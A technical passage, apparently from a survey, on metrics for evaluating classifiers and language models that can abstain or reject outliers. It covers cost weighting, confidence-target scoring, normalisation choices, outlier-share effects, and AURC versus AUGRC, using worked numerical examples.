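If a user can express all the harms in one unit, c can be calculated from them. Suppose a mislabelled inlier costs a company €200, an accepted outlier €600 and a needlessly rejected inlier €80. Then c = 600/(200 + 600) = 0.75, and dividing the €80 by the same total gives a price of 0.1 for each rejected inlier. The price of 0.3 used earlier would correspond to €240, which is more than the €200 cost of the mislabelling that rejecting an inlier might prevent.

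The harms often have no common unit. Narasimhan and colleagues suggest that abstaining on an inlier may cost money, while an embarrassing answer to an outlier may damage a reputation. Pietraszek thinks a cost model suits fields where the costs are explicitly given but may be difficult to apply where someone has to estimate the cost of abstaining. Xia and Bouganis argue that a practitioner can set the relative cost of the two mistakes freely, whereas nobody controls the outlier share. They are right, but a practitioner who is free to choose the relative cost may still not know the right value. *Plugin estimators* describes c as a measure of how averse a user is to answering outliers, so it is more a preference than a fact about the world. The paper's value of 0.75 is a test setting, not an estimate of harm in any application.

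Some methods don't require the user to state a cost. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes one that chooses the classifier with the highest area under the ROC curve instead of the lowest total cost. Others set limits on particular errors. These methods still trade one kind of mistake against another, and the user may not notice at what rate.

A rough value of c is often enough to choose between rejectors. In the earlier comparison, rejector A accepted 60 outliers and 45 errors, while B accepted 100 outliers and 5 errors. A has the lower weighted sum for any c above 0.5, so a user who is sure that accepting an outlier does more harm than accepting an error can choose A without picking an exact value for c.

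### Scores that reward right answers

Tests of question-answering systems often use a single score that adds points for right answers and subtracts them for wrong ones. Yao and colleagues use one such score, *effective reliability*, in their study of questions about text in images and videos. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1 and an abstention scores 0, with values in between for partly correct text. Effective reliability is the average over all questions.

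Such a score needs no separate penalty for abstention, since a system that withholds a right answer misses a point. Withholding a wrong answer does not lower the score. By contrast, the penalty for rejected inliers used earlier is the same whether the withheld label was right or wrong.

Yao and colleagues compared several ways of deciding when Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles text and images, should abstain. On a broad test of reading text in images, instructing the model to say "I don't know" gave an effective reliability of −0.164, which is worse than never answering. A threshold on the average probability of the words in the answer gave 0.108, and checking whether repeated answers agreed gave 0.120. These last two scores are close, but the published accuracies imply that the probability threshold answered about 23% of questions with 73% accuracy, while the agreement check answered about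 16% with 87% accuracy. If a wrong answer lost three points instead of one, the threshold would score about −0.02 and the agreement check about 0.08.

The penalty implies a level of confidence at which answering becomes worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose choosing that level first and deriving the penalty from it. For a confidence target t, a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). If the chance of being right is q, the expected score for answering is

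q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when q is above t, so a system should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds the target. They give penalties of 1, 2 and 9 for targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The penalty of 2 is a mistake, since the formula gives 3 for a target of 0.75 and 2 for a target of 2/3.

The next table gives the total scores for the invented test set, counting accepted outliers as wrong answers.

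| Abstention rate | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score, t = 0.5 | Score, t = 0.75 | Score, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 720 | 280 | 440 | −120 | −1,800 |
| 10% | 715 | 185 | 530 | 160 | −950 |
| 20% | 695 | 105 | 590 | 380 | −250 |
| 40% | 565 | 35 | 530 | 460 | 250 |

The 20% row has the best score at a target of 0.5, and the 40% row has the best score at the two higher targets. A score is positive exactly when answered accuracy is above the target, so only the 40% row, with an answered accuracy of 0.942, has a positive score at t = 0.9.

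The same reasoning applies when abstentions earn points, as with the +0.4 in the I-CALM prompt. A correct answer there scores +1 and a wrong one −1, so an answer with probability q of being correct has an expected score of q − (1 − q), which exceeds 0.4 when q is above 0.7. A model that maximized its expected score would therefore answer only when it was more than 70% sure.

At t = 0 there is no penalty for a wrong answer, so a guess can never score worse than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues argue that this encourages language models to guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They concede that a penalty based on real harms would be impractical, because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They propose stating the target in the instructions for each question. Even an arbitrary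 target is then fair because it is stated in advance, and one model can be best at every target by adjusting how readily it answers.

This resolves the objection about unknown penalties for a benchmark, but not for a deployed system. A hospital still needs to decide how confident the system should be before it answers. The score also gives every wrong answer the same penalty, so it does not distinguish accepted outliers from misclassified inliers. A tester can distinguish them by using two penalties. Subtracting 1 for a misclassified inlier and 3 for an accepted outlier, the same ratio as c = 0.75, gives 470 for the 20% row and 500 for the 40% row.

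*Trust, or Don't Predict* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues, 2025) proposes another variant, in which the weights depend on the classifier's confidence. The score counts only answers above a confidence threshold. It rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones in proportion to confidence, so a mistake made with 99% confidence lowers the score more than one made with 91% confidence. This is useful for finding overconfident classifiers, but it doesn't measure harm, since a mistake made with high confidence may be less serious than one made with low confidence.

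When developers train a model on a reward-and-penalty score, the penalty they choose also shapes how the model behaves. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) objects that training with fixed rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions builds in a single attitude to risk. For example, a model trained this way with a penalty of 1 would learn to answer whenever it was more than 50% sure, which is far too often for a user who thinks a wrong answer is nine times as bad as a right one is good. Wu and colleagues had tried putting a confidence target in the prompt during training, but their model did not learn to behave differently at different targets. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right* presents a training method meant to fix this, so that the model decides whether to answer based on the target a user states.

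## Ways to normalise the combined error

The weighted sum grows with the size of the test set. Doubling the test set from 1,000 to 2,000 inputs, with the same mix and the same rejector, would double every sum in the previous section. Papers therefore divide the sum, but they use different divisors. The choice affects what the result means and sometimes which system looks better.

### Four normalisers

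Write S for the weighted sum. Four ways to turn it into an error rate are:

- **Accepted inputs:** S / number of accepted inputs
- **All inputs:** S / number of test inputs
- **Largest possible sum:** S / ((1 − c) × number of inliers + c × number of outliers)
- **Group rates:** (1 − c) × selective risk + c × share of outliers accepted

The invented test set with c = 0.75 gives these values:

| Abstention rate | Weighted sum | Accepted inputs | All inputs | Largest possible sum | Group rates |
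|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 170 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.486 | 0.775 |
| 10% | 106.25 | 0.118 | 0.106 | 0.304 | 0.471 |
| 20% | 56.25 | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.161 | 0.240 |
| 40% | 16.25 | 0.027 | 0.016 | 0.046 | 0.065 |
| 100% | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Dividing the total weighted error by the number of accepted inputs gives the average weighted error per answer. Xia and Bouganis defined the combined error this way in 2022, and *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* does the same. The value lies between 0 and the larger of c and 1 − c, so here it can't exceed 0.75, which it reaches if the system accepts only outliers. It is undefined if the system abstains on every input, because the total and the count are both zero.

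Dividing the total weighted error by the number of inputs gives the average weighted error per input, with abstentions counted as zero. It equals the average weighted error per answer times coverage, which in the 20% row is 0.0703 × 0.8 = 0.056. On this test set it can't exceed 0.35, and it falls to 0 when the classifier abstains on every input.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) explains when each of these two denominators is appropriate for tests without outliers. A patient whose scan was accepted wants to know how often accepted predictions are wrong, so the tester should divide by accepted inputs. Someone judging the whole system wants to know the chance that an incoming scan will lead to an undetected mistake, before knowing whether the system will accept it, so the tester should divide by all inputs.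 Traub and colleagues call the result the generalised risk and prefer it for summarising performance over many thresholds.

The largest possible sum in this example is 350, from 0.25 for each of 800 misclassified inliers and 0.75 for each of 200 accepted outliers. Dividing a system's sum by this maximum gives the harm it causes as a fraction of the worst possible harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the maximum is fixed for a given test set and c, this version ranks systems in the same order as dividing by the number of inputs. The top end of the scale is of little practical use, since a classifier that is right on 90% of inliers and never abstains scores 0.486.

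Franc and colleagues use group rates, so the combined error is a weighted average of two error rates, each measured within its own group. It ranges from 0 to 1 when every wrong label has a loss of 1. In the 20% row it is 0.25 × 45/740 + 0.75 × 60/200 = 0.240. Like selective risk, it is undefined when the system accepts no inliers, but Franc and colleagues rule this out by requiring the system to accept a minimum share of inliers.

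### Dividing by the cost of a simple alternative

None of these values shows whether the system is worth using. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) proposes dividing a system's expected cost by that of the best naive system, one that makes the same decision for every input. A result above 1 means the user would do better to always make that decision.

This doesn't work for the combined error as it stands, because always abstaining is a naive decision with a cost of 0, which would make the divisor 0. It works if abstentions have a cost above 0. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) sets such a cost for a system that sends support tickets to a department or passes them to a person. A correct routing costs 0, a human check 1 and a wrong routing 5, and the paper averages these costs over all tickets.

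The next table applies those prices to the invented test set, with accepted outliers counted as wrong answers.

| Abstention rate | Cost of abstentions | Cost of wrong answers | Cost per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1,400 | 1.400 |
| 10% | 100 | 925 | 1.025 |
| 20% | 200 | 525 | 0.725 |
| 40% | 400 | 175 | 0.575 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 1.000 |

If 700 of the inputs are cats, as in the earlier example, always answering "cat" costs 1.5 per input. Always abstaining costs 1, so it is the best naive decision and the last column is already normalised. At a 10% abstention rate, the system is slightly worse than sending everything to a person. This result depends heavily on the costs assigned. If a wrong answer cost 4 instead of 5, the 10% row would come to 0.84. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* describes its own costs as illustrative and makes its conclusions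 conditional on them.

A reference cost also helps when a tester averages results over several datasets. *Cost-Sensitive Classification* compares five algorithms on five medical datasets. The tests for heart disease cost far more than those in the other four datasets, so a plain average would mostly have reflected that one dataset. The paper therefore divides each cost by a "standard cost" for the dataset. This standard is lower than the largest possible cost, so the worst possible result is above 100%.

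### Rankings at one abstention rate and across rates

Dividing the weighted sum of errors by the number of accepted inputs never changes the ranking of systems that share a test set and an abstention rate. If the test set has N inputs and every system abstains on a fraction a of them, each accepts (1 − a)N inputs, so every sum is divided by the same positive number. This holds even if the systems use different classifiers.

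When classifiers abstain at different rates, they accept different numbers of inputs, so dividing by accepted inputs can rank them differently from dividing by all inputs. If the classifier in the 20% row rejected another 40 inliers, 10 of which it would have mislabelled, the weighted sum would fall from 56.25 to 53.75 and the combined error per input from 0.0563 to 0.0538. But the classifier would accept 760 inputs instead of 800, so the combined error per accepted input would rise from 0.0703 to 0.0707.

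The same can happen when a tester matches systems on the share of inliers they accept, as Franc and colleagues do, or on coverage measured over inliers alone, as Li and colleagues define it. Suppose another rejector also accepts 740 inliers but lets through 25 errors and 67 outliers, instead of 45 and 60. Its weighted sum is slightly worse, at 56.5 against 56.25, but its average per answer is slightly better, at 0.0700 against 0.0703, only because the seven extra outliers raise the number of answers from 800 to 807.

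A short calculation shows when rejecting one more input lowers the average cost of an answer. Let the system accept n inputs, with n greater than 1, and let k be the cost of the input it now rejects: 0 for a correctly classified inlier, 1 − c for a misclassified one and c for an outlier. The average falls if

(S − k)/(n − 1) < S/n

Multiplying both sides by n(n − 1) gives nS − nk < nS − S, which simplifies to

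k > S/n

Rejecting an input therefore lowers the average only if that input contributes more error than the current average. The same holds for a batch, with k replaced by the batch's average contribution. The 40 inliers in the example above contribute 2.5 in total, or 0.0625 each, which is below 0.0703.

In the original four rows, each batch of rejections lowers the total by more per item than the average at that point. The last 200 rejections lower it by 40, or 0.2 each, when the average was 0.0703, so the average falls to 0.027.

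### When rejecting a mistake raises the average

In their main tests, Narasimhan and colleagues use c = 0.75 and make half of the test inputs outliers. A misclassified inlier then counts as 0.25 and an answered outlier as 0.75. If the system answers everything, the outliers alone contribute 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 to the average, so the average starts at 0.375 or more. Rejecting a misclassified inlier makes the average worse, because it removes a value below the average.

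Take 500 inliers, 50 of which the classifier mislabels, and 500 outliers. The table shows three ways to use the first 50 rejections.

| Inputs rejected | Weighted sum | Accepted inputs | Average cost of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 387.5 | 1,000 | 0.388 |
| 50 outliers | 350 | 950 | 0.368 |
| 50 misclassified inliers | 375 | 950 | 0.395 |
| 50 correctly classified inliers | 387.5 | 950 | 0.408 |

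A rejector that found every misclassified inlier with no false alarms would raise the average error from 0.388 to 0.395. Rejecting those inliers lowers the average only once it is below 0.25. If the system rejects outliers first, the average falls below 0.25 after more than 275 of the 500 outliers have been rejected. At c = 0.75, the problem arises at low abstention rates whenever outliers make up more than a third of the test set. It can't arise at c = 0.5, because both kinds of mistake then have a weight of 0.5 and the average can't exceed 0.5.

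Despite this, comparisons at a fixed abstention rate are still fair. Among the three ways to reject 50 inputs, rejecting mistakes still scores better than rejecting correct answers, as it should. Comparing one system's results across thresholds can be misleading, though. A developer who sees the error rise as the system begins to abstain may conclude that the rejector is faulty, when it is actually removing mistakes.

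The other normalisers don't have this problem. Rejecting a misclassified inlier always lowers the weighted sum, so it also lowers the cost per input and the share of the largest possible sum. It lowers the group-rate error too, unless every accepted inlier is misclassified. Rejecting a correctly classified inlier leaves the cost per input unchanged, but it raises selective risk, and therefore the group-rate error, if the system accepts any misclassified inliers.

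### Group rates and pooled counts

The objective in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* uses shares of each group, but its metric pools the counts. To see when the two agree, let there be N_in inliers and N_out outliers, of which the system accepts and misclassifies E inliers and accepts O outliers. Then

objective = (1 − c) · E/N_in + c · O/N_out

pooled sum = (1 − c) · E + c · O

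If both groups have M inputs, the pooled sum is M times the objective. Conversely, if c is strictly between 0 and 1, and the pooled sum equals the same constant times the objective for every possible E and O, then the groups must be equal in size, because comparing the terms in E gives a constant of N_in and comparing the terms in O gives N_out.

With unequal groups, the pooled sum still corresponds to a weighted sum of shares, but with a different outlier cost:

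outlier cost on shares = cπ / (cπ + (1 − c)(1 − π))

In the invented test set, where π = 0.2, a user who sets c = 0.75 in the pooled version puts only 0.15/0.35 = 0.43 of the weight on the share of outliers accepted.

The two versions can rank systems differently even at the same abstention rate. Both rejectors in the next table abstain on 200 of the 1,000 inputs. The alternative rejector accepts five fewer outliers but 20 more errors than the one from the 20% row.

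| Rejector | Errors accepted | Outliers accepted | Pooled sum | Objective in shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the 20% row | 45 | 60 | 56.25 | 0.239 |
| Alternative | 65 | 55 | 57.5 | 0.227 |

The alternative makes four more errors for each additional outlier it detects. This worsens the pooled version, where an outlier counts as much as three errors, but improves the objective, where an outlier counts as much as 12.

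The mismatch affects the additional tests by Narasimhan and colleagues in which the groups are unequal in size. In their metric, an accepted outlier always counts as much as three errors. In their objective, it counts as much as nine when a quarter of the inputs are outliers, and as much as one when three quarters are. Their methods are designed for the objective, so these tests score them with a different weighting. One of their methods still had the lowest error in nine of the ten comparisons at those two shares. The exception was a set of scene photographs at 75% outliers, where two rival methods had errors 0.002 lower.

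Franc and colleagues use a version that also differs slightly from this objective, because selective risk divides the errors by the number of accepted inliers instead of all inliers. If the system accepts a share φ of inliers, this gives inlier errors 1/φ times as much weight. The density ratio in their optimal rule therefore has the weight c · φ/(1 − c), with φ set to the required minimum. For example, the weight is 0.9 when c = 0.5 and the minimum is 90%.

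### How the outlier share changes the result

The table takes the rejector from the 20% row, keeps its threshold and changes only the share of outliers in the test.

| Outlier share | Accepted inputs | All inputs | Largest possible sum | Group rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.070 | 0.240 |
| 0.20 | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.161 | 0.240 |
| 0.50 | 0.195 | 0.120 | 0.239 | 0.240 |

The system's behaviour on inliers and on outliers is the same in all three rows, yet the average loss per answer rises almost tenfold. Only the group-rate version stays constant, because neither selective risk nor the share of outliers accepted depends on π. This makes it convenient for benchmarks that combine datasets of very different sizes. The ImageNet test of Franc and colleagues uses 45,000 inliers and outlier collections of 5,640 to 49,000 images, so combining the inliers with one whole collection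 at a time would give outlier shares between 11% and 52%.

The effect is large in published results. Narasimhan and colleagues repeated one experiment with different shares of outliers, using CIFAR-100 photographs as inliers and house numbers as outliers. The table shows the baseline, maximum softmax probability, measured by the area under the curve of average penalty per answer against abstention rate. A lower area is better. The last column shows the area for an ideal system that classifies every inlier correctly and rejects all the outliers before any inlier.

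| Outlier share | Softmax baseline | Ideal system |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.063 | 0.000 |
| 25% | 0.166 | 0.026 |
| 50% | 0.307 | 0.115 |
| 75% | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| 99% | 0.731 | 0.708 |

The ideal values follow from a simple integral. At an abstention rate a below π, the ideal system still accepts a share π − a of the test set as outliers, out of 1 − a accepted in total. Its average cost is c(π − a)/(1 − a), and it drops to 0 once a reaches π. The area is therefore

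c · (π + (1 − π) · ln(1 − π))

Even a perfect system has a larger area at 75% outliers than the baseline has at 25%. An area of 0.303 could therefore be perfect on one test set and poor on another. At 99% outliers, the area barely differs between good and bad methods. All 12 methods tested on five outlier datasets at that proportion scored between 0.709 and 0.739.

The share of outliers in the test can also change which method is better. CCE, a rival to the baseline, adds a "reject" output to the network and trains it on a mixture that includes outliers. With house numbers as the test outliers, the baseline had a lower error than CCE at 25% outliers (0.166 against 0.175) but a higher one at 75% (0.488 against 0.460). At 1% outliers, where nearly all of the error comes from inliers, CCE did much worse than the baseline (0.105 against 0.063). The ranking changed because CCE was better at rejecting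 outliers but worse on inliers.

Xia and Bouganis found similar crossovers on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The softmax baseline was best when misclassified inliers made up most of the error, and other methods improved relative to it as outliers became more common or more costly. The energy score, which uses the network's raw outputs before they become probabilities, clearly beat the baseline when images plainly different from the training classes, such as textures and noise, were common. On outliers that resembled the training classes, it did worse than the baseline at every outlier share.

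### Reweighting to a deployment mix

Some papers fix the proportion of outliers by sampling. *MARVEL* (2026), which proposes an outlier detector for medical images, draws equal numbers of inliers and outliers for each of its curves of error against coverage. A perfect system then has zero error up to 50% coverage on all three datasets, which gives the results a common reference. But few clinics would expect half of their images to be outliers, so the errors at higher coverage are a poor guide to what a clinic would experience.

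A tester who expects an outlier share of π* in deployment can instead reweight the results. Each test inlier gets the weight (1 − π*)/(1 − π) and each test outlier gets π*/π, and the tester recomputes the counts with these weights. In terms of rates, if the system accepts and misclassifies a share e of inliers, and accepts a share φ of inliers and a share ρ of outliers, then

average cost of an answer = ((1 − c)(1 − π*)e + cπ*ρ) / ((1 − π*)φ + π*ρ)

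Suppose the expected share of outliers is 2% and we use the invented test set. Each inlier then counts as 0.98/0.8 = 1.225 inputs and each outlier as 0.02/0.2 = 0.1. In the 20% row, the 45 errors become 55.1, the 60 accepted outliers become 6 and the 800 accepted inputs become 912.5. The weighted sum is 18.3, so the average weighted error per accepted input is 0.020 instead of 0.070.

The abstention rate also falls, from 20% to 8.75%, because most of the rejected outliers are gone. A tester who wants to compare systems at a 20% abstention rate in deployment therefore has to reweight the results at every threshold and find the one that gives 20%, rather than reuse the old threshold.

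As with precision, reweighting can't correct for outliers in deployment that differ in kind from those in the test set. Giving a small group more weight also magnifies its sampling error. If the system accepts 30% of the test outliers, the 95% margin of error on that share is about 6 percentage points with 200 outliers and about 20 points with 20. If half of the inputs in deployment are outliers, the 20-point margin becomes a margin of about 0.075 on a cost per input of 0.12.

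The expected share of outliers is often unknown, but a rough estimate may be enough to choose between two systems. Of the two rejectors that traded four errors for each outlier, the one from the 20% row has the lower combined error per input when outliers make up less than 25% of inputs, and the other does above that. A user who is confident that outliers will stay below 10% can therefore choose the first without a more precise estimate.

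## Comparing classifiers across abstention rates

The table lists the metrics for the invented test set. The combined error uses c = 0.75 and divides by the number of accepted inputs.

| Abstention rate | Conditional accuracy | Answered accuracy | OOD precision | OOD recall | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.900 | 0.720 | undefined | 0 | 0.170 |
| 10% | 0.917 | 0.794 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.118 |
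| 20% | 0.939 | 0.869 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.070 |
| 40% | 0.966 | 0.942 | 0.46 | 0.925 | 0.027 |

As the system abstains more, both accuracies and recall rise, and the combined error falls. Precision falls because the rejector catches the easy outliers first and then rejects more and more inliers. All four rows describe the same classifier with the same score, but if the 10% and 40% rows were presented as two different products, a buyer might wrongly conclude that one was more accurate and the other better at detecting outliers.

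Raising the threshold guarantees only some of these changes. The next table shows results for the same classifier when 400 inputs are rejected in three different orders.

| Order of rejection | Conditional accuracy | Answered accuracy | OOD precision | OOD recall | Weighted sum | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example's score | 0.966 | 0.942 | 0.46 | 0.925 | 16.25 | 0.027 |
| Random (expected values) | 0.900 | 0.720 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 102 | 0.170 |
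| Correct answers first | 0.800 | 0.533 | 0 | 0 | 170 | 0.283 |

A higher threshold only adds rejections, so recall cannot fall and the weighted sum cannot rise. With the worst ordering, they stay at their starting values of 0 and 170. The accuracies, precision and the combined error can rise or fall, depending on how well the score orders the inputs, but precision always ends at the outlier share, 0.20, when the system rejects everything. Random rejection also raises recall, to 0.40 here, so a rise in recall is not evidence that the score orders the inputs well.

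### Matching the abstention rate

The simplest remedy is to compare systems at the same abstention rate. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why with two imaginary language models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right. The other answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first model therefore gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions and right answers to 4.95%, compared with 8% and 72% for the second. These figures don't show which model is better at deciding when to abstain, because the second might also be 99% accurate if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

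Any single score over all questions has to assign abstentions a value, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Overall accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer. The rate of wrong answers counts it as a right one, so a model can lower this rate by withholding answers at random. Accuracy minus the rate of wrong answers counts an abstention as halfway between right and wrong.

If a system abstains based on a threshold, the tester can move the threshold to match another system's abstention rate. A language model trained to say "I don't know" usually has one fixed abstention rate, so the tester has to adjust the other system. Zhang and colleagues did this to evaluate TruthRL, a training method that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared the trained model with the same starting model without TruthRL training, adjusting a threshold on the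 starting model's confidence score to match abstention rates.

They also split the error rate into parts. Let r₀ be the error rate of the starting model when it answers everything, and a the abstention rate. Let D be the failure precision, the share of abstentions on which the starting model would have been wrong. Let G be the number of answers that training corrected minus the number it spoiled, divided by the number of questions answered. Then

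error rate among answers = (r₀ − a · D) / (1 − a) − G

A threshold doesn't change the answers, so its G is 0. In the 20% row of the invented example, r₀ is 0.28, counting outliers as errors, and D is 0.875. The error rate is (0.28 − 0.2 × 0.875)/0.8 = 0.131, which is one minus the answered accuracy of 0.869. When two methods start from the same model and abstain equally often, any difference in their error rates must come from D or G.

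TruthRL learned to answer better, but it abstained no better than a good threshold would. Over nine combinations of model and question set, D averaged 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy, a score that measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. D averaged only 59.5% for a threshold on the probability of the answer's words, so a comparison with that threshold alone would make TruthRL look much better at abstaining. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from G, which averaged 5.1%.

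Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only for accuracy and added a threshold afterwards. At matched abstention rates, these models had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, though their error rate was lower in only 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage over two other abstention-training methods was larger, at 8.1 and 9.4 points.

Sometimes no threshold gives the required rate because many inputs have the same score. The tester can then reject a random part of the tied group. Suppose the invented system has no threshold between 20% and 40% abstention. Rejecting a random half of the 200 tied inputs gives, on average, 630 right answers out of 700, an answered accuracy of 0.900. Averaging the two published accuracies would give 0.905, which is slightly too high. The tester should interpolate counts rather than ratios because the two rows have different numbers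 of answers.

A comparison at one abstention rate may not hold at another, so some papers report results at several. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, gives the error rate at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare diseases, compares a system's raw confidence score with its margin, usually the gap between the top two scores. In one of its tests, the margin was better over the whole range of coverage, but the raw score was 8.2 points better at the 10% operating point. There was too little data to establish either difference.

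### The area under the risk-coverage curve

A tester can sweep the threshold across its whole range instead of choosing a single abstention rate. The *risk-coverage curve* plots the error rate among accepted inputs against coverage. The area under it, AURC, is the average error rate over all levels of coverage, so a lower AURC is better. The curve can use any of the error measures above. In this section, an error is any wrong answer, including any answer to an outlier.

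To see what the area rewards, rank n inputs from the most confident (rank 1) to the least confident (rank n). Let Rₖ be the error rate among the top k. Then

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

An error at rank i is among the top k whenever k is at least i, and it adds 1/k to each of those error rates. Its total contribution to the area is therefore

(1/n) · (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n)

Traub and colleagues propose averaging the generalised risk instead, which divides the accepted errors by all n inputs at every threshold. They call the result AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. The same error now adds 1/n at each of the n − i + 1 thresholds that accept it, so it contributes

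(n − i + 1) / n²

The numerator in the paper's appendix is n − i − 1, which must be a mistake, because it would make the contribution of an error at the last rank negative. The table shows both contributions for ten inputs.

| Rank of the error | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.01 |

In a test set of ten inputs, an error at rank 1 adds 29 times as much to AURC as one at rank 10, and ten times as much to AUGRC. Moving an error from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers AURC by 0.100, more than moving it from rank 5 to rank 10 does. The imbalance in AURC grows with the size of the test set. Among 10,000 inputs, an error at rank 1 adds 14 times as much to AURC as one in the middle of the ranking, and twice as much to AUGRC.

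A system can therefore have a better AURC than another even if it is less accurate and its confidence scores separate right from wrong answers less well. In the next table, AUROC is the probability that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one.

| Ranks of the errors, out of 10 | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.11 |
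| 5 and 6 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.11 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.18 |

The system with three errors has a better AURC than the one with errors at ranks 1 and 10, although it is less accurate and ranks its errors less well. Traub and colleagues regard this as a flaw in AURC. A user who needs very low coverage might disagree, because the latter system gets its most confident answer wrong. But AURC is misleading for a user who wants 60% to 90% coverage. At those levels, the system with errors at ranks 1 and 10 has half the error rate of the system with errors at ranks 5 and 6, yet its AURC is twice as high.

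Traub and colleagues set five requirements for a measure that covers all thresholds:

- It should depend on both the accuracy of the classifier and the ranking of its errors.
- It should improve whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same.
- It should judge the ranking by how far it is from the best order.
- It should work with any confidence score, not only one that comes from the classifier's probabilities.
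- It should allow other kinds of loss than right or wrong.

By their analysis, AURC fails the second and third requirements. AUROC for errors ignores the classifier's accuracy and works only for right-or-wrong outcomes. They also reject the Brier score, a common measure of probability forecasts, partly because it needs probabilities and partly because it can change when the ranking does not. AUGRC meets all five. It also has a simple formula when each answer is either right or wrong:

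AUGRC = accuracy · (1 − accuracy) · (1 − AUROC) + ½ · (1 − accuracy)²

This is half the probability that two randomly drawn inputs are both misclassified, or that only one is and it has the higher confidence. Traub and colleagues leave out the "half" when they explain the formula in words. For a finite test set, the formula is exact if the tester joins the points of the curve with straight lines. Doing so lowers the first two AUGRC values in the table from 0.11 to 0.10.

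Linear interpolation between the four rows and the point where the system rejects everything gives an AUGRC of 0.062 for the invented test set. Averaged over all levels of coverage, 6.2% of inputs would get a wrong answer that the system does not reject. Random rejection would give an AUGRC of 0.14.

The formula also implies that AUGRC ranks two scores for the same classifier exactly as AUROC does, because the classifier's accuracy is the same for both. *One Score, Two Decisions* confirms this on its own data and therefore reports only AUROC. AUGRC adds information beyond AUROC when the classifiers differ.

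Traub and colleagues tested 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, using Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark for failure detection. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six datasets. On CIFAR-10, a score from a network with an extra output for abstaining rose from eighth to third, while one that averages predictions as parts of the network are randomly switched off fell from fifth to seventh. The first method had higher accuracy and a better ranking, but four of its 446 mistakes were among the 27% of images with the highest confidence. Those four images were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC had penalised the method heavily for what may have been labelling errors.

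Some changes in rank are less important than they look. On another dataset, BREEDS, the five methods ranked fourth to seventh, with ties, have AUGRC values between 0.00686 and 0.00689. The rankings were mostly stable when Traub and colleagues resampled the test images, but a difference of 0.00003 would matter to very few users.

### What an average over thresholds assumes

AURC gives equal weight to every coverage level, including those a user may never choose. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, interpret it as the expected error rate for a target coverage picked uniformly at random. In the invented example, AURC is about 0.096, of which 0.035 comes from coverage below 60%. That part of the curve is irrelevant to a company that must answer at least 80% of inputs.

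AURC also includes the unreliable error rates at very low coverage, down to the error rate on a single answer, whereas Ortiz leaves out error rates based on fewer than 50 answers. Traub and colleagues suggest using the area under only part of the curve when some range of coverage is irrelevant. This seems sensible as long as the tester fixes the range before seeing the results.

In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection, which is that a metric may not rank models as a user with uncertain losses would. They call a metric decision-aligned if some fixed weighting of possible losses gives the same ranking as the metric on every dataset. They prove that the area under the retention curve, which is closely related to these areas, has no such weighting for the decisions they study. They work out the case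 of abstention for models that predict a number, with a squared-error loss for each prediction and a fixed loss for abstaining.

In AURC, the penalty for a classifier's error depends on its confidence on the other inputs. Suppose instead that a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and an abstention has a penalty of 0.3, so that the classifier should answer whenever its confidence is above 0.7. A wrong answer given with a confidence of 0.8 then adds 1 to the total, whatever happens on the other inputs. In AURC with ten inputs, the same error adds 0.293 if the other nine have lower confidence and 0.010 if they have higher confidence. No weighted average over different abstention penalties can reproduce this, because for any given abstention penalty the total is a sum of separate penalties for each input.

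This objection is much weaker for users who can abstain only a fixed number of times than for users who can say how bad an abstention is compared with an error. If a clinic's doctors can review only 100 scans a day, whether the system answers on one scan depends on its confidence in the others. Averaging over possible limits is then coherent, even if weighting them all equally is unrealistic.

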